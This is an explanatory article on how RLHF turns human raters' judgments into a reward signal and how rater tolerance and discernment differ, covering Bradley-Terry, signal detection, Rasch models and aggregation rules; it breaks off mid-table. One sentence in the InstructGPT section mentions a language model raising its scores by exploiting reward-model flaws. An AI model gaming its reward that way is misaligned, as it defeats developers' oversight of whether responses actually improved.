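# Whose sensitivity should set the reward signal when raters' tolerance thresholds differ

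## How raters' judgments become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of what the models write. A computer can verify a sum or run code, but it has no comparable test for whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues observed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). For such qualities, developers pay people, known as raters, annotators or labelers, to judge the responses. Software turns the judgments into a number called the reward, and training makes responses with a high reward more likely.

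Raters disagree for more than one reason. Some have a low tolerance threshold, so they object to milder flaws. Some are more discerning, and can tell a flawed response from a sound one when other people can't. The language model still usually learns from a single reward, so the choice of raters or the formula for combining their ratings determines whose view counts and how much.

### From judgments to a trained model

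A language model is first trained to predict text, so it tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones. Developers can improve it by having people write good answers for it to imitate, but this is expensive, and matters such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method. RLHF therefore uses these comparisons to train the model.

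The philosopher Steve Coyne describes the simplest form of the method in four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Raters rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one rater judged the same output, the developers combine the judgments by an aggregation rule, such as majority vote. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no rater has seen. Then they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

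The best-documented case is still InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who first wrote example answers and later ranked the model's own responses, four to nine at a time. Each ranking yields several pairwise comparisons, from six for four responses to 36 for nine. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model already trained on the example answers, removed the final layer that produces words, and used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train the rest to output one number per response.

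In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. The researchers also penalized the language model for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, training may raise scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of improving the responses. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

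Developers usually repeat these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which teams keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. This method relies on the same assumptions about how people choose, so it does not solve the problem of raters who disagree.

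In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families and described a growing reliance on feedback from other AI models. Wang and colleagues pointed out, however, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge responses in 2025, even though they had access to the strongest models.

### Flags, scores and choices

The simplest of the three common forms a rater's judgment can take is a yes/no flag. InstructGPT's raters flagged whether a response made up facts, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. A flag shows which side of the rater's tolerance threshold a response fell on, but not how far from it, so a mild slight and a vicious insult can get the same "yes". The wording of the question also matters. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially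 harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

A scale, say from 1 to 5, lets raters show how good or bad they think a response is. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 3 may express the same opinion as another's 4, and an average score reflects the raters' scoring habits as well as the quality of the response.

In the third form, a pairwise choice, raters pick the better of two responses, so they don't need a common scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each category of painting. Each expert scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings reached 0.795 when based on comparisons and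 0.697 when based on scores. The same experts judged the same paintings both ways, so the difference comes from the form of the question, though the study tested paintings rather than chatbot responses.

Comparisons do not record how acceptable a rater finds each response, which is an important limitation when raters' tolerance thresholds differ. A rater who finds both responses unacceptable still picks the less bad one, and that choice is recorded the same way as a choice between two excellent answers. Comparisons can also omit how strongly the rater prefers one response. Some forms let raters record this, such as an early interface for Anthropic's Claude models that had an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Yet almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps the ratings separately, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert in *On “Preferences”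 and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. Raters can also give written critiques, which could state exactly what they noticed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists critiques among several further kinds of feedback. Lambert adds that developers do not often make extensive use of such feedback because it is harder to collect.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to rewards, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r_A for the reward of response A and r_B for the reward of response B. The probability that a rater picks A is then

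P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. With equal rewards it predicts 50%, and as A's lead grows the probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

Training starts from the raters' choices and looks for the rewards that make those choices as probable as possible. For each choice, the software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to that choice. In the case above, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Each vote for A raises A's reward relative to B's, and each vote for B lowers it. If A wins 73 of every 100 choices and nothing else affects the two rewards, the gap between them settles at about 1.

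The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same 73%, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the raters' own example answers scored zero on average. A negative reward therefore does not mean that anyone objected to the response.

### Where one rater's view gains or loses weight

The choice of raters is the first step that can give some people's tolerance thresholds more weight than others'. Developers decide whom to hire, what to tell them and whom to drop. OpenAI, for example, screened its contractors partly for their ability to spot potentially harmful outputs. Instructions can matter as much as hiring. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to follow their own opinion. Many projects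 instead give raters an external rubric, so the raters are partly applying somebody else's threshold. Outsiders can seldom check any of this, since Chalkidis found little in developers' documents about how they select and train raters.

The next shift comes when developers combine several people's labels for the same item. Coyne distinguishes between giving the reward model a single yes or no and giving it the percentage of raters who said yes. That percentage, kept as a fraction, is a soft label. A single yes or no treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) criticize this practice in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* for teaching the model unjustified confidence.

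HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows how much the rule for combining judgments can affect the result. Three to five raters compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgments that agreed most with each other, averaged them and rounded the result. If three raters answer 2, 2 and 1 and two others answer −3, the rule drops both −3s and the item enters the dataset as a 2, a clear preference for the second response, with no trace of the two raters who thought it much worse. If even the three closest judgments lie more than two points apart, the whole item is removed. Wang and colleagues attribute such a spread either to the task being too subjective or to raters having "missed important aspects". In the second case, the rule discards items on which some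 raters noticed more than others. A single rater can also remove an item by judging that neither response is valid.

Outlying labels are often not mistakes, which weakens the case for such filters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

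Fitting the reward model is the last step that can change how much each rater counts, and the least visible. The standard formula has no term for who made the choice. It assumes, as Liu and colleagues put it, that all raters share one preference mechanism; *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likens this to treating them as interchangeable sensors. Fitting one reward to everyone's choices on that assumption, known as Bradley-Terry pooling, can misrepresent people whose preferences are strong or well informed. Unless corrected, it also gives more weight to raters who do more work. In the five-country dataset, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

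Ideally, many people would judge every item and the data would show who judged what, but neither is common. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, because of cost, most of their comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, even though pairs of their raters agreed only about 73% of the time. MultiPref has four raters per item, two experts and two crowdworkers. This is more than usual, so *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one label in four at random to imitate typical data collection. With one rater per item, there are no judgments to combine and any disagreement between raters is hidden. It still affects the fitting step, where it looks like random noise.

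Huang and colleagues note that many open preference datasets also leave out rater identities, and HelpSteer2 at first included only mean scores. Without names or code numbers, nobody can tell whether the objections to a hundred items came from a hundred people or from one, or whether that one person tended to be right.

### Ten raters and a condescending remark

In a hypothetical case, ten raters judge two responses to the same question. Response A is plain and sound, and all ten give it 4 out of 5. Response B is more polished but contains a subtly condescending remark. Seven raters miss the remark and give B a 5, while the other three notice it and give B a 2.

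The ten raters also compare the two responses directly many times. People are not perfectly consistent, so each rater's choices vary. Those who notice the remark choose A 95% of the time, while those who miss it choose A 30% of the time, when its plainer style happens to appeal to them.

| Raters | Score for A | Score for B | How often they choose A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who miss the remark | 4 | 5 | 30% |
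| Three who notice it | 4 | 2 | 95% |

The seven raters who liked B were careful and honest, and most of B deserves their approval. But B still contains the remark, and the language model will write for many people, some of whom will notice remarks like it. The developer sees only the scores, so it can't tell whether the three 2s reflect the remark or a private dislike of some harmless phrase. It has to decide whether the reward model should learn to rank B above A, as most of the raters would, or A above B, as the other three would.

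## Low tolerance and fine discernment are different things

The three raters who gave response B a 2 were more sensitive to the condescending remark than the other seven. But "sensitive" can mean having a low tolerance threshold or having fine discernment, and a rater can have either without the other. Someone who objects to almost everything will mark down almost every flawed response, but also many responses that have nothing wrong with them.

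### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists measure tolerance and discernment separately with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes/no judgments. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out the terms "hit" and "false alarm." Here, a rater's hit rate H is the share of flawed responses they object to, and their false-alarm rate F is the share of sound responses they object to.

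The theory assumes that each response makes an impression of some strength on the rater, who objects when the impression passes a certain level. Flawed responses make stronger impressions on average, but some sound ones look bad and some flawed ones look fine, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. If the curves are equally wide, two formulas recover the distance between them and the level at which the rater objects:

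d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The distance d' (read "d-prime") measures discernment and is 0 for a rater who objects to flawed and sound responses equally often. The criterion c is the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it is negative for strict raters and positive for lenient ones. Confusingly, the technical name for d' is "sensitivity". Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, defines sensitivity as the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the criterion as the tendency to give one answer rather than the other.

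In a hypothetical test, three raters judge the same 300 responses, of which 100 are flawed and 200 are sound.

| Rater | H | F | d' | c | Flawed responses flagged | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 50 | 40 |
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 80 | 100 |
| Discerning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 80 | 10 |

The strict rater and the discerning rater catch equally many flaws, so a developer who counted only caught flaws would think them equally good. But more than half of the responses the strict rater flags are sound, compared with one in nine for the discerning rater. The strict rater is no better than the lenient one at telling flawed responses from sound ones, and only has a lower threshold for objecting. To catch 80% of the flaws, the lenient rater would have to object to half of the sound responses as well. With the strict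 rater's threshold, the discerning rater would catch 95% of the flaws and object to only 21% of the sound responses.

People who object more readily can be less discerning. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, six examiners judged ultrasound images of a salivary gland. Two of them leaned towards calling what they saw malignant, but they were worse than the best examiner at telling malignant cases from benign ones.

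A rater can even have a negative d'. Laubrock asked six open-weight language models whether a person or an AI wrote various German texts, and compared each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. This training lowered d' by 0.34 on average, and the models' answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it shifts the criterion for all texts equally. Making such a rater stricter or more lenient would therefore not correct its ranking.

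The formulas are less reliable when the two bell curves differ in width, because d' then changes with the threshold even if the rater's ability to detect flaws stays the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models over 168,000 trials and found unequal widths in all of them. In studies of human memory, z(H) typically rises by only about 0.80 for each rise of 1 in z(F). At that rate, the lenient rater's d' would fall from 0.84 to 0.67 if the rater became strict enough to object to half of the sound responses. A small gap in d' between a strict and a lenient rater may therefore reflect only their different thresholds, but the gap between 0.84 and 2.49 is too large to explain this way.

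### Putting thresholds on a common scale

Signal detection theory requires responses already known to be flawed or sound. Examiners who grade essays usually have no such answer key, and they have long differed in how harshly they grade. Education researchers estimate each examiner's harshness with the many-facet Rasch model, which uses only the pattern of judgments.

For a yes/no flag, write s for the severity of a response and t for a rater's tolerance threshold. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that the rater objects is

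P(objects) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's threshold in place of the second response. Bramley (2007) notes in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing exam standards, that the two models share the same form. A rater objects half the time to a response whose severity equals their threshold, and more often the further its severity is above the threshold. Software fits the severities and thresholds, both measured in logits, to the recorded judgments just as it fits rewards to choices. A response that draws objections even from raters who rarely object gets a high severity, and a rater who objects to responses that nearly everyone else accepts gets a low threshold.

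The full model handles questionnaires with several questions and graded answers. It predicts the odds that rater j gives item n the answer k on question i, instead of the next lower answer k−1:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is how much of the measured quality item n has, δ_i is how hard it is to get a high answer on question i, α_j is rater j's threshold, and τ_k is the extra step up to answer k.

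Most of this literature calls α_j the rater's "severity", which can be misleading. A high α_j always means that the rater is reluctant to give high answers. A "severe" rater is therefore strict in an essay study, where high answers are good marks, but lenient in a hate speech study, where high answers mean "more hateful".

Raters can differ widely in strictness while agreeing about which work is better. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores all correlated with human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and the most generous model were 219 points apart. Correlation doesn't reflect this gap, because adding 219 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli could remove most of the correctable error by comparing each model's scores with human scores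 on 30 to 100 essays and adjusting for the difference. The adjustment did not reduce the models' other disagreements with human graders, and having the same model grade an essay repeatedly made its scores more consistent but not much more accurate.

On a graded scale, each rater has several thresholds, one between each score and the next. *VetScore* (2026), which rated the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions, estimated these thresholds separately for each rater. The thresholds differed substantially, so the study corrected for them before combining the ratings.

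The basic Rasch model, however, gives each rater a threshold but assumes that all raters are equally discerning. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) explains that the model assumes better students have a better chance of passing, whatever the rater's threshold. Two raters who pass the same number of students get the same threshold, even if one passes the strong students and the other passes the weak ones. In the example above, the lenient rater and the discerning rater each flagged 90 of the 300 responses, so the basic model would give them identical thresholds and show no other difference between them.

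A generalized version multiplies the severity of each response by the rater's own slope. A rater with a steep slope goes quickly from accepting to objecting as responses get worse, while one with a slope near zero objects at random. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, also let this discernment change during a session, since raters may learn or tire, and estimate how much each rater's threshold varies from one case to the next.

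### Nine AI raters on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the Rasch model to compare AI raters with people. The study started from a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for killing a large group of people. Nine AI models then answered the same questions about 70 of the comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values from the human ratings, which placed the models' thresholds on the human scale.

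All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human rater, meaning they were stricter and readier to see hatefulness in a comment. GPT-5.4 came closest to the median person, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was the strictest, at −1.27. That gap of 1.09 logits multiplies the odds of choosing the answer that rates the comment as more hateful by about three. Where GPT-5.4 would be equally likely to pick either of two neighboring answers, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the one with the more hateful rating about 75% of the time. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more lenient.

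The models still ranked the comments much as people did. Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale using only the AI ratings of 5,990 comments, and its ranking correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. This suggests that the AI raters differed from people mainly in their tolerance thresholds.

A single number for a rater's threshold is an average, though, because the models' thresholds varied with circumstances. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more lenient, and the odds of a more hateful answer from GPT-OSS 120B fell by almost half. All nine had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than for other comments, while most had higher ones for comments about gay people. The models also had low thresholds for the general label "hate speech" but high ones for agreeing that a comment was dehumanizing or called for violence.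 For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters but only 11% of the AI raters agreed that it called for mass killing.

### Whether higher scores mean worse content

Some raters mark everything low, some use only the ends of the scale, and some give high scores almost at random. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) designed two measures to distinguish these habits from a real response to severity. Both compare a rater's score for each item, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful), with a yes/no reference verdict.

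Monotonic precision area is high if the share of items that the reference counts as violations rises with each step up a rater's scale, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. It falls if a higher score brings no increase. Weighted recall area is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counted as failures. A rater who separates violations from harmless items but scatters the violations at random over scores 1 to 4 would do well on weighted recall and poorly on monotonic precision.

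Mishra and colleagues tested both measures on 30 simulated raters who scored 1,000 items. When they lowered some of the raters' higher scores, monotonic precision barely changed because higher scores still went with worse items. Weighted recall fell because more violations now tied with harmless items. They also simulated raters who gave severe items random scores above 0 and everything else a 0. For these raters, weighted recall held up and monotonic precision dropped. The measures therefore distinguish a reluctance to use high scores from high scores that carry no information, but they do not completely remove the effect of scale use. A rater can lose monotonic precision just by never giving a 1 or a 3.

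The researchers applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images by people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. They first used ratings from experts who followed written guidelines as the reference. Against this reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision, though their weighted recall was similar to that of other groups. For sexual content, monotonic precision was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for white raters, while weighted recall was 0.62 and 0.64. The Latinx raters could separate violations from acceptable images about as well as white raters, but their finer gradations matched the guidelines less closely.

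The result changed when Mishra and colleagues judged the same ratings against a reference taken from the other groups of ordinary raters instead. Groups of Black raters then scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive, while the experts' guidelines may cover them. For images with biased content, Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive of all ethnic groups to severity as the guidelines defined it.

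A second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, had no expert reference, so the crowd again served as the standard. Raters for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision, and those aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. According to an earlier study, the comments came from websites popular with young people, who may know the slang and the style of the attacks. If so, the young raters' advantage would come from familiarity with the material and might disappear on other material.

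A low value on either measure therefore shows a mismatch between a group and a reference, and either may be missing something. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. Hits and false alarms have the same problem, since someone has to decide which responses count as flawed, and who gets to decide is partly a question of legitimacy.

### What cancels when raters compare

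British exam boards used to compare their standards by asking judges whether a script was above or below a standard the judges had fixed in their minds. Bramley describes how the boards later switched to asking which of two scripts was better, partly because a judge's harshness would then no longer matter.

The same arithmetic applies to flaws in AI responses. If a rater with threshold t sees two responses with severities s_A and s_B, they exceed the threshold by s_A − t and s_B − t. A choice between them depends on the difference:

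(s_A − t) − (s_B − t) = s_A − s_B

A rater's threshold cancels out when they compare two responses. If the responses have severities of 1 and 3, a rater with a threshold of 0 objects to both, and a rater with a threshold of 4 usually objects to neither. Both raters see a difference of 2, and they prefer the milder response equally often.

Differences in discernment still affect the results when raters compare two responses, although differences in tolerance cancel out. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a rater shown one flawed and one sound response picks the sound one with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. The lenient and strict raters from the earlier example would both be right 72% of the time, although one flagged twice as many responses as the other. The discerning rater would be right 96% of the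 time.

A rater's threshold cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both responses. If a rater tolerates jokes about one group more than jokes about another, as the AI raters did with hateful comments, that difference still affects how the rater compares a joke about one group with a joke about the other. Bramley notes that all judges must also have the same quality in mind. A rater who cares about politeness and one who cares about accuracy will disagree about pairs no matter how strict either is.

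The other exception is a rater who doesn't notice flaws below a certain severity. Such a rater sees responses with severities 0 and 2 as equally good and has to choose between them on some other basis. Exam judges who couldn't tell two scripts apart were told to toss a coin. Raters of AI responses are more likely to go by length, polish or tone, as the seven who missed the condescending remark did. Coin tosses add noise that averages out over many raters, but a shared liking for polish pushes the reward in one direction, and adding more raters with the same liking wouldn't correct it.

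Tolerance thresholds thus matter most when a developer collects flags or scores, and discernment when it collects comparisons. Studies of graders fit this pattern. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, describes attorneys whose pairwise judgments recovered the order of answers of known quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. The review also cites US exams on which an AI judge given the rubric did about as well scoring answers as comparing them, so comparisons are not always better. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges agreed on the better of two candidates 88% of the time when they compared them directly and 75% of the time when they scored them separately. Their separate scores for overall quality were already more reliable. Agreement is also weaker evidence than the attorneys' success,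 because two judges with the same blind spot would agree too.

### Data that can tell the two apart

To tell whether a rater is strict or discerning, a developer has to record who judged what and test raters on sound responses as well as flawed ones. On a test with only flawed responses, the strict rater and the discerning rater above would both score 80%.

Measuring discernment takes many judgments per rater. With 20 flawed and 20 sound responses, the strict rater's estimated d' of 0.84 would have a margin of error of about ±0.83, so this person might be guessing. With 200 of each, the margin would shrink to about ±0.26. Few preference datasets have close to that many judgments per rater. In the five-country dataset, the median rater completed only 26 conversations.

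Estimating thresholds takes less data, as Sunkavalli's 30 to 100 essays indicate. Raters don't all have to judge the same responses, as long as enough shared responses link them. If no trusted reference exists, a generalized Rasch model can use these shared responses to estimate each rater's discernment as well, but it then uses the other raters as the standard. It will therefore underestimate the discernment of a rater who alone notices a real flaw, and further tests are needed to distinguish that rater from one with a personal quirk.

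Flags also can't show why a rater let something pass. One rater may have noticed the condescending remark and found it tolerable, while another missed it. The developer can show both raters two versions of the response that differ only in the remark. The tolerant rater will usually choose the version without the remark, while the rater who misses it will choose each version about half the time. Comparisons don't record whether either version is acceptable, so the developer also has to ask about each one separately.

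## What majority votes and mean scores lose

When several raters judge the same response, developers usually combine their answers by majority vote or averaging. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, describes majority voting as standard practice. Either method can erase a correct objection, and hiring more raters can make this more likely.

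### Why a larger panel flags less

Suppose 30% of available raters would object to a response. A single rater picked at random flags it 30% of the time. A panel of three flags it by majority if at least two object. All three object with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and exactly two object with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, so the panel flags the response 21.6% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

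| Raters on the panel | Chance of a flag if 30% of all raters would object | Chance of a flag if 70% would object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 92.2% |

With 101 raters, the chance of flagging the first response falls below one in 50,000. A larger panel more accurately measures whether more than half of all raters object. Fewer than half object to this response, so adding raters only makes it more certain to pass.

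If raters differ only in their tolerance thresholds, a majority flags a response when its severity exceeds more than half of those thresholds. The vote therefore applies the median rater's threshold, however much stricter the others are. It also gives no extra weight to more discerning raters, so if three out of ten notice a real flaw, they still have only three votes.

### The mean and the median

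In the example of the condescending remark, seven raters gave response B a 5 and three gave it a 2, while all ten gave response A a 4. B's mean is (7 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 4.1, so the flawed response wins by a tenth of a point. If one of the seven had given B a 4, the two would have tied. B's lead is larger under the median, 5 to 4, because the median doesn't depend on how low the three low scores are.

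The mean does respond to the strength of an objection. If the three had given B a 1 instead of a 2, its mean would have dropped to 3.8 and A would have won. When everyone who notices the remark gives B a 2, A wins if more than a third of the raters notice it. When they all give B a 1, A wins if more than a quarter notice it. Since 1 is the lowest score, A cannot win if fewer than a quarter notice the remark, whatever score they give B.

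Averaging therefore loses less than voting. With five random raters, B's mean falls below A's if at least two of them notice the remark, which happens 47% of the time if 30% of all raters would notice it. B loses a majority vote only if at least three notice, which happens 16% of the time. But B's average over all raters is still 4.1, so with enough raters B wins almost every time under either rule.

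### Dropping scores that stand out

Some developers remove outlying scores before averaging. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues added two raters if the first three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, then kept only the three closest scores. HelpSteer3-Preference later kept the three closest scores too. If raters judged response B this way, those scores would always be three 5s or three 2s, so the average would match a majority vote. B would get a 2 only if at least three of five raters noticed the remark, which has a probability of 16.3%.

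The researchers and their contractor excluded about half of the ratings they collected, including those from people who consistently disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines contributed, but excluding ratings that disagree with the rest also raises agreement automatically. The data was still useful, since a reward model trained on it had the top score on RewardBench in June 2024. That benchmark checks whether a model prefers the response already marked as better, so it can't reveal flaws that the people who marked the responses also missed.

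Filtering out whole raters has a similar effect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of finding spammers from their answers alone. It used two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one of the datasets, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who gives every response a 5 without reading it would agree with the majority about response B, while the three who noticed the remark would look unreliable.

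### What soft labels keep

A soft label records that 30% of the raters objected. Suppose a model predicts that a rater will object with probability q. If the majority's label is "no objection", the training loss is −log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0, so training pushes the model towards certainty that the response is fine. With the soft label, the loss is

−0.3 log(q) − 0.7 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.3. The model can now learn to distinguish a response that 30% of raters object to from one that 2% object to, although a majority vote gives both the same label.

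Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared majority labels with soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, and for each pair 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The model's uncertainty about each pair correlated with human disagreement at 0.64 when it was trained on soft labels and 0.49 when it was trained on majority labels. Making every label less certain by the same amount did not produce this improvement, so the benefit came from information about which pairs people disputed. Accuracy at predicting the most common answer hardly changed.

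Soft labels need more raters than most datasets have. Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 30% of people would object, a panel of three will include no objectors 34% of the time. Kohli's models needed about 10 raters per pair to match the overall shares well, and 20 to 50 to learn which pairs were disputed. If each item has only a few votes, it may be better to train on the votes one at a time. This worked better than soft labels in *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026), a study of image labels.

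Even with many raters, a soft label doesn't record who objected. It also doesn't record how strongly they objected, unless it keeps the share of raters who chose each point on a scale.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues measured how useful such details are in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025). They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used some people's answers to predict the others'. On a five-point scale, a method based on the share of people who chose each score needed 18 people to predict as well as a neural network given about 10 people's individual scores. The network could learn, for instance, that one person was usually harsh and adjust for it. With yes/no answers, the network still needed 17 people, so knowing who answered helped much more when the answers also showed how strongly people felt.

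A soft label also has to affect the final decision. If the developer rejects a response only when more than half of raters are predicted to object, the result is a majority vote again. The developer could instead set a lower cutoff, or even reject a response on any objection.

### Where offensive becomes hateful

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 online posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

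Raters disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labeled offensive, compared with 50.5% of those labeled hate speech and 35.5% of those labeled normal. Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign that people draw the line between offense and hatred in different places. Part of the difference could arise anyway, because "offensive" is the middle category and borders both of the others.

The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, an early, small language model. They trained one on majority labels and one on soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and they averaged these outputs to get its answer.

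| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts disputed only as hateful or offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong about those posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the post's single final label, so an answer that matched a dissenting rater's counted as wrong. This scoring partly explains the lower accuracy on disputed posts. The confidence figures show the effect of majority labels more clearly. When the model trained on majority labels was wrong about whether a post was hateful or offensive, it still gave its answer an average probability of 71%. Soft labels lowered this confidence but left accuracy almost unchanged, probably because the model still had to answer with its most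 likely label.

HateXplain's raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decision, which let Muhumuza and colleagues check whether disagreements came from misreading. They looked at pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words that either rater had highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many of these raters understood the post the same way but judged it differently.

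Highlighting the right words doesn't rule out error, since a rater can still choose the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from mistakes. They also had no information about the raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether a strict rater's threshold reflected a shared culture or a personal reading.

### Training on votes, averages and every rating

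The HateXplain study tested classifiers, which label text but don't write it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared aggregation rules by training language models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender. Participants scored each response they saw on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

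The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and trained seven open models on each using direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score compared with the same models before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
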